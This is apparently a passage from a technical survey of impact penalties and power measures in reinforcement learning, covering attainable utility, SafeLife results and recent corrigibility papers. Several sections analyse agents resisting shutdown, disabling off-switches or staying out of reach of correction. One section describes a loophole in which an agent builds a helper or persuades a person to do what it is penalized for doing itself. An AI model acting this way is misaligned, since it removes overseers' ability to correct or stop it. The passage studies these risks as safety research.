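| The original two | 1.33 | 65% | 1 (D) | 2 (A and B) |

The last column counts the rooms that the agent reliably chooses when the weights are fitted to a reward of 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere. The pair with the highest average hides the central room, whose reward is always zero. Its average of 1.69 is exactly what an agent with three independent rooms would earn. The square scores slightly lower, but closing any room lowers its average by 0.23, so it is clearly better for noticing lost options.

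So the features that maximise the average are not necessarily the ones we should use to measure it. Ollivier warns that training on Gaussian rewards alone tends to produce narrow features, and argues that a mixture of priors has the best chance of covering the tasks people later set. In this example, adding single-room goals would favour the square.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, solves a different version of the problem, for agents that stay close to a reference policy, such as the one that gathered the data. The best features are the patterns of reward for which the choice of action matters most, meaning those with the largest advantages relative to their size. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the reference policy does on average from the same state. The best features are the same whether the rewards are white noise, single random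 goals or scattered goals, which is good evidence that they don't depend on one arbitrary prior.

The best features depend on the discount rate γ. Let P be the transition matrix of the reference policy and Δ = I − P. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, the best features are the eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)\* with the largest eigenvalues, where the star denotes the time-reversed version of the matrix. These eigenfunctions vary slowly over long distances. With γ = 0, the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its actions, and the best features capture the sharpest differences.

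Laplacian eigenfunctions are the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ\* with the smallest eigenvalues. They match the best features for patient agents if the reference policy's movements look the same when run backwards, as in the random walk on the ring, but not in general. For example, a moving car cannot return to its previous position and speed in one step. Ollivier suggests that Laplacian eigenfunctions may have done well in the earlier tests because they are close to the best features.

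This result assumes a heavy penalty for departing from the reference policy, so applying it to average optimal value requires some caution. An optimal agent has no such penalty and may do things the reference policy almost never does. The paper also gives no algorithm for learning the best features.

*SUAF* (Tang, Miao et al., 2026) builds on this work by separating an action's immediate reward from its delayed effects. When rewards depend only on the state, as they do here, only the delayed effects matter. A singular value decomposition splits these effects into independent patterns, each with a strength σ. Keeping the k strongest patterns minimises both the average and the worst-case squared error in the advantages. For rewards of size 1, the worst-case error is γ/(1−γ) times the strength of the strongest pattern left out. At γ = 0.99, leaving out a pattern with σ = 0.01 can therefore cause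 an error of 0.99, so features that look negligible can matter when γ is close to 1.

One can also use the decomposition to identify parts of a reward that are safe to leave out because they have no effect on the delayed advantages, such as a part that concerns weather the agent cannot influence. But Tang and colleagues define these advantages relative to a reference policy. If that policy never unlocks room F once the agent reaches its door, having the key does not change the delayed advantages, and the decomposition may leave out the seeds.

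### Checks to run

Ollivier proves that the Bellman error on new rewards is useless for choosing features. This error measures how far the learned values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. With white noise rewards, the expected squared error is the number of state–action pairs minus the number of independent features. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, any 50 independent features give 350, however well they were chosen.

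**Held-out rewards.** A better test uses rewards that played no part in choosing the features. For each one:

1. Fit the weights, and record the largest error in any state as well as the average error.
2. Find the best policy for the linear reward and measure what it earns under the true one.
3. Solve the true reward separately, in a simulator if necessary, and compare.

The choice of rewards matters more than their number. Bendib and colleagues observe that benchmark tasks are usually natural variations on what a body can do, such as different gaits, jumps or flips. A high score on them is weak evidence about seeds or archives. People who would bear the losses should propose some of the goals, including ones about rare objects. Even if 30 goals drawn at random from a population all pass, the failure rate in that population could be nearly 10%.

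Zheng and colleagues use another check that needs no new goals. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which policies are best, so if doing this changes a trained agent's choices, its training has gone wrong. Passing this check gives no information about what the features leave out.

**Policies that the features can't distinguish.** In a small, known environment, we can find, for each state y, two policies with equal feature totals whose occupancies of y differ as much as possible. All the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program. In the four rooms, the agent's share of time in D can change by 100 percentage points without changing the feature totals, its share in C by 40, and its shares in A and B by 30 each. If we add room F, the figures for A and F are both 100.

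For larger environments, Agarwal and colleagues offer a shortcut that writes every occupancy as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of learned patterns that depend only on the environment's dynamics. Computing each pattern's feature totals shows which combinations of patterns have totals of zero. Another option is to search recorded observations for pairs with nearly identical features but very different images or sensor readings, and show them to people. If someone thinks the rewards in such a pair should differ by δ, then ε is at least about δ/2 for that goal.

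The last check is to add features and see whether the ranking of states changes. Standard normal weights are best for this because an idle feature then has no effect on the average. With these weights, a new feature can raise the average but never lower it, so a rise alone means little. A change in the ranking means the original features left out something relevant to the comparison.

For example, suppose one state offers a choice between A and B, and another offers a choice among A, C and F. With the two original features, the first state has the higher average, 0.564 against 0.399. Adding the feature for seeds reverses the order, because the first state stays at 0.564 while the second rises to 0.681. Adding ten features that describe the agent's position might never have reversed it, so a stable ranking is evidence only about the kinds of features that people thought to try.

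## Using the average in an impact penalty

One simple impact penalty is the amount by which an action lowers average optimal value. The attainable utility penalty instead averages the absolute changes in optimal value across goals. The two penalties are equal when an action only removes options, but they can differ greatly when an action exchanges some options for others.

### Averaging changes or comparing averages

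Let Q(w; s, a) be the most an agent can earn under weights w if its first action in state s is a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. For linear rewards, the penalties are

attainable utility penalty = E|Q(w; s, a) − Q(w; s, ∅)|

fall in the average = E[Q(w; s, ∅)] − E[Q(w; s, a)],

where the expectations are over w. Turner and colleagues define the first one for any finite list of auxiliary rewards, linear or not. The list doesn't have to include the correct reward.

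Exchanging access to rooms A and C for access to B and C, as in the earlier example, leaves the average at 0.318, so the fall in the average is zero. The attainable utility penalty is 0.450, made up of an average loss of 0.225 from directions such as (1, 0) and an average gain of 0.225 from directions such as (0, 1). (Room D is closed throughout this section, and the weights come from the circle.)

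If an action has an average loss L and an average gain G, the attainable utility penalty is L + G and the fall in the average is L − G. These are equal when G = 0, which is always the case if the set achievable after acting lies inside the set achievable after doing nothing.

| Options after doing nothing → after acting | Loss L | Gain G | Attainable utility penalty | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
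| A, B, C → A, B | 0.093 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| A, B, C → C only | 0.543 | 0 | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| C only → A, B, C | 0 | 0.543 | 0.543 | −0.543 |
| A, C → B, C | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0 |
| A, B, C → C, E | 0.167 | 2.807 | 2.974 | −2.640 |

If every direction is possible, the attainable utility penalty is zero only when the two sets have the same convex hull. It is therefore positive for every exchange that changes the optimal value of some linear goal, but like the average, it misses changes in anything the features leave out.

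The attainable utility penalty also responds to changes that have nothing to do with options. If an agent ends up stuck in one room instead of another, its average is 0 in both cases, but the penalty is 2/π times the distance between the rooms' features, which is 0.270 for room D instead of room C. Turner and colleagues intend the penalty to cover changes to the state of the world as well as lost abilities, so we cannot read it as a measure of lost power.

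The agent's reward is the task reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the total optimal value after doing nothing, so the scaled penalty measures change as a percentage of that total. In the grid-world experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, a change of 100%. The agent therefore received 1 − λ for reaching the goal, which is negative when λ is above 1, and at those settings it never finished.

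Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward doesn't change the penalty, but at γ = 0.996 it adds 250 to each optimal value, so dividing by this scale gives a smaller penalty. Weights from the circle cause a worse problem because optimal values can then be zero or negative. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids both problems.

The penalty is small for actions that the agent can easily undo. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states with certainty in at most k steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal value for any reward function differs between the two states by at most (1−γᵏ)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.97 and k = 5, this limit is 4.7, while optimal values can be as high as 33.3. The penalty for pushing a crate aside is therefore much smaller if the agent can push it back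 than if the crate is wedged in a corner.

### Penalizing decreases, increases or both

Krakovna and colleagues express these choices in one formula, a weighted sum of f(value after doing nothing − value after acting) over many goals. Only decreases in value count if f(d) = max(d, 0), while both decreases and increases count if f(d) = |d|.

A penalty on decreases does nothing to stop an agent from resisting shutdown, as the off-switch tests showed. It still seems natural, because nobody minds if an agent becomes better at pursuing the right goal. It is also 0.225 for exchanging A for B, a change that a penalty on the average would miss. A penalty on the fall in the average is worse. In the third row of the table, where doing nothing leaves the agent with only one room, it becomes a bonus of 0.543 for resisting.

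A penalty on increases alone would discourage the agent from resisting shutdown, but it would let the agent destroy its own options without penalty. Turner and colleagues penalize changes in both directions because they want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down. As a result, the agent is also penalized for harmless improvements. When it exchanges A and B for the distant room E, 94% of the penalty is for the gain.

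Even the absolute penalty can miss resistance to shutdown if it compares optimal values only one step ahead. Suppose the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the optimal value of staying on hardly changes. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is then at most 1, instead of the 250 that staying on forever is worth at γ = 0.996. Turner and colleagues fix this by imagining that the agent does nothing for several steps after either choice and comparing the optimal values at the end. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, with more weight on earlier steps, to avoid picking one moment.

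Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in penalties on increases, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong. These penalties count only what the agent itself can do, so the agent could build a second agent, or persuade a person, to do things it would be penalized for becoming able to do itself. This works only if building the helper incurs little penalty and the agent doesn't control the helper once it starts. The loophole doesn't defeat penalties on decreases, because a more capable helper doesn't reduce the penalty for the agent's own lost abilities. But those penalties are less effective against a powerful agent, which has so many possible actions that it can probably cause great harm while keeping all its own abilities.

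### When the agent learns its goal later

The best argument for preserving the average itself comes from Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They consider an agent that doesn't know its reward function at first. A person reveals it at a random time t, which doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and the agent acts optimally from then on. The problem is how the agent should act before t.

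The two periods contribute separately:

- Before time t, the agent can't adapt to the true reward. Averaged over the possible rewards, it collects R̄(s) in each state it visits, where R̄ is the mean reward function.
- At time t, it can earn the optimal value of its current state under the true reward. Averaged over the possible rewards, this is the state's average optimal value.

Rewriting the second part in terms of POWER gives the theorem:

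expected return = (1−γ) E[Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)].

The sum runs from i = 0 to t, and the expectations are over the time t and the states visited. The return is on a per-step scale. The best waiting policy therefore trades off expected reward against POWER. The paper compares this to a taxi driver who has no passenger yet and waits somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

Only POWER matters if R̄ is the same in every state or if γ = 1. Linear rewards with weights from the circle meet the first condition because the weights average to zero, so R̄ is zero everywhere. With weights between 0 and 1, R̄ is half the sum of a state's features. The agent then has a reason to wait in a state with high feature values even if it has few options there.

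If the agent has the same chance p of learning its goal at every step, it can find its best waiting policy by solving an ordinary planning problem. The reward in each state is

R̄(s) + [p/(1−p)] × (average optimal value of s),

and the discount rate is (1−p)γ. With p = 0.01, for instance, 10 extra units of average optimal value are worth giving up 0.1 of expected reward per step. One can also subtract the average optimal value that some default policy would have led to at the same time. This makes the formula look like an impact penalty without affecting the best policy, because the agent has no control over the subtracted term.

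This formula has no absolute value, so gains cancel losses. If an agent has to choose between keeping A and C and keeping B and C before it learns its weights, and those weights are drawn from the circle, it should be indifferent. If the weights are (1, 0) with probability ¾ and (0, 1) with probability ¼, it should keep A and C, because that pair's average is 0.75 and the other's is 0.25. The attainable utility penalty would instead favour whichever pair the agent gets by doing nothing. That is a poor rule if we trust the distribution of goals, but a reasonable precaution if we don't trust it and the present arrangement reflects what people want.

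Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is hard to specify and that they have not derived the absolute penalty as a solution to their game. They call the choice among absolute changes, decreases and signed changes "more of an art than a science".

They also warn that maximizing its own POWER may be a bad idea for an agent that shares a world with people. The agent might prevent people from correcting it, or go so far away that they can no longer reach it. The theorem can't account for either danger, because it assumes that the correction arrives whatever the agent does. If disabling an off-switch keeps more options open, the formula assigns it a higher value and leaves out the loss of the correction. The case for preserving the average is therefore strong only for an agent that cannot influence when or whether it learns its goal.

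### Scores after a correction at step ten

The same paper tested the absolute penalty in two grid worlds from the 2019 work. In one, the agent can push a crate into a corner, and in the other it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. The penalty used 20 random auxiliary rewards. After ten steps, the researchers replaced the task reward with a "true" reward that the agent had never seen. The agent's score was what it had earned under the true reward so far plus the most it could still earn, with γ = 0.996. The table gives the penalized agent's score minus that of an agent trained on the task reward alone.

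| True reward | Crate world | Person world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards, mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random rewards, median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Share of random rewards with a higher score | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The opposite of that reward | −2 | −20 |

The fourth row is unsurprising, as the paper says, because its authors designed the penalty to pass those tests. The last row is more informative, because the penalized agent did almost as well under the opposite reward. It could still cause the side effect after the correction and had lost only a few steps. An agent that has already wedged the crate in a corner cannot undo that.

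The random rewards test the theorem's criterion most directly. Each state's reward was uniform between 0 and 1, so the first ten steps are worth the same on average whatever the agent does. The mean difference therefore comes almost entirely from the average optimal value at step ten. On the scale of POWER, it is about 0.065 in the crate world and 0.005 in the person world. So the absolute penalty preserved the average in the first world but had almost no effect on it in the second. The researchers did not know why the two worlds differed. One possible reason is that bumping into the person makes few states unreachable, so it barely changes the optimal value for most random rewards, even if people would mind it a lot.

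In an additional experiment, the researchers removed the absolute value and got the same policies. This is weak evidence that the average is as good a basis for a penalty as the absolute changes. As printed, their formula subtracts the *rise* in the average, so an agent that loses options receives a bonus. If an agent with that incentive still leaves the crate out of the corner, the two worlds are too simple, or the penalty too weak, for the formulas to produce different policies.

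### The SafeLife experiments

SafeLife is a video game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. It can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. Its task reward does not depend on green cells. The side-effect score measures how far the final green patterns are from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds 4 to the score.

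In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained their penalized agents in three stages:

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train the compressing network, an autoencoder, which reduced each screen to a single number in the main experiments.
2. That number became the auxiliary reward, and a second network spent a million steps learning its optimal values.
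3. The agent trained on the task for another 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's strength gradually rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

They varied this schedule slightly for the two harder tasks. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, relative to the unpenalized agent | Task reward, relative to the unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells in marked places | 27.8% | higher |
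| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create gray cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, and on two of them the agent also earned more reward. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning as well as restraining it. The agents mostly faced the same eight levels in training and testing, and results varied a lot depending on which levels were drawn. The figure given earlier, just over half the side effects, comes from a later set of runs on the first task with the same default settings.

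A cruder penalty on any change to the starting grid caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility penalty on the second and third tasks, though its agents earned less reward. It caused fewer side effects partly because little moves by itself in those levels, so the penalty is nearly the same as the side-effect score. The attainable utility penalty has its clearest advantage on the fourth task, where the world keeps changing and agents trained with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

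The researchers also replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values in a shrunken picture of the screen. On the fourth task, this version removed 48% of the side effects and earned as much as the autoencoder version. It did slightly worse than the autoencoder version on the third task and no better than having no penalty on the second. On the first task, it had as many side effects as another unpenalized learner.

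Finally, they varied the settings on the first task, trying 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers per screen; 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards; four penalty strengths; and 8, 16, 32 or unlimited levels. For each number of levels, even the worst penalized version had fewer side effects than the unpenalized agent. Using more numbers usually increased side effects, and so did using four or eight auxiliary rewards. One exception was 16 numbers with unlimited levels, which substantially reduced side effects without reducing reward. With a final penalty strength of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher strengths it stopped moving.

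### One direction instead of an average

The default version used one feature and one auxiliary reward, so it tested a single reward direction. With one feature, the achievable set is a segment, and the penalty tracked only its upper end. An agent that lost only the ability to keep the feature low would have received no penalty. The main SafeLife results are therefore not evidence about an average over many goals.

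In the four-room example, checking the optimal value in only one direction can miss a large change. Rooms A and B are equally good under the weights (0.71, 0.71), so neither closing A nor exchanging it for B changes the optimal value for those weights. But closing A lowers the average over the circle from 0.543 to 0.318.

The versions with several rewards didn't cover many directions either, because every weight was between 0 and 1. When there are many features, two independently drawn vectors of such weights have a cosine of about 0.75, so they are only about 41° apart. Vectors drawn from the sphere would typically be nearly at right angles. Eight such rewards therefore represent similar goals, and none of them gives a higher score for keeping a feature low.

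Turner and colleagues suspect that one reward was enough because optimal values are strongly correlated across rewards. Destroying a pattern would then reduce the agent's prospects for most goals, including the one used in the penalty. This is plausible for damage that only removes options, since shrinking the achievable set cannot raise the optimal value for any reward. It is less plausible for changes that replace some options with others, which help some goals and hurt others.

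The experiments only partly support this explanation. If almost any reward would do, the random projection should have worked about as well as the autoencoder, but on two tasks it removed few or none of the side effects. Extra rewards should also have been harmless, but they made the results worse. Poor value estimates could explain both failures, since richer rewards were harder to learn. In that case, the single reward may have worked as much because it was easy to learn as because it was typical of other goals. Exact optimal values for many rewards would help settle this, but SafeLife is far too large to compute them.

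Learning errors also affect the two penalties differently. Suppose the estimated change in value for each reward has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An action that changes nothing then has an average absolute penalty of about 0.8σ, however many rewards we use, because absolute errors can't cancel. If the errors are independent, they cancel in the average of the signed changes. The absolute penalty can therefore push an agent towards inaction just because its value estimates are poor.

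### Tests and proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have returned to small grids. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the 2026 work that adjusts the penalty's strength during use, includes a direct comparison with a fixed strength. An agent crosses a 10×12 grid inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rise and fall with the seasons. There is one auxiliary reward per species, equal to minus the number of that species in the agent's square, so each is linear with a single nonzero weight. After every step, the adjustable version sets

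new λ = λ + η(harm − target),

where harm is 1 if the agent harmed anything and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size.

The adjustable version earned 70 and the fixed one 62, at nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% and 22.5% of steps). In a 70-step trial in summer, when animals were plentiful, the adjustable version harmed 61 animals and the fixed one 88. In winter the adjustable version harmed 55 and the fixed one 19, because the adjustable version became less cautious and explored more. The paper defends this as the right trade-off, but that depends on how much an animal is worth compared with progress towards the goal. The experiment tests how to set λ, not whether random goals can stand in for unknown ones, since its auxiliary rewards specify the harm in advance. The adjustment also requires someone to recognise harm, which is hard when nobody has foreseen the side effect.

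The paper proves that a large enough λ always makes the agent fall back on its safe default action, provided that every other action has a positive penalty. This condition is a reason to base the penalty on absolute changes. If the penalty were the change in the average, exchanging A for B would have a penalty of zero, and no λ could prevent it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's objectives instead of weighting them with λ. One objective, ranked above the ordinary task, is to minimise the average absolute change in a set of auxiliary utilities, which may include whether the off-switch remains within reach. No amount of task reward can outweigh this objective. This removes the risk of setting λ too low, but an agent that strictly follows the ranking would give up a large task reward to avoid a tiny change in one auxiliary utility. The proposal is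 theoretical and leaves open which auxiliary utilities to use.

All these penalties leave open whose options they protect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preserves the agent's own futures. An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. It is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent's task is to reach a goal quickly, and smashing vats can shorten its route. The penalty is the average decrease in optimal value over random rewards.

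In the simplest level, where the vats are empty, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. In a similar level with a person trapped in a vat, it cut the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%. Without the penalty, the agent broke the vat and saved the person only because the vat was in its way. It left the vat alone when penalized because breaking it would have reduced the agent's own options.

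Tong and colleagues then added a reward for the average change in the *person's* optimal values, this time letting gains and losses cancel. They estimated these values by applying the agent's own value estimates as if the agent stood where the person was. The agent had learned from experience that falling into a vat leaves it stuck, so freeing the person counted as a large gain, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. The estimate works here because the person and the agent can do much the same things. It would be much less reliable for a robot and a person with different abilities, or for a person whose goals are unlike the random rewards.
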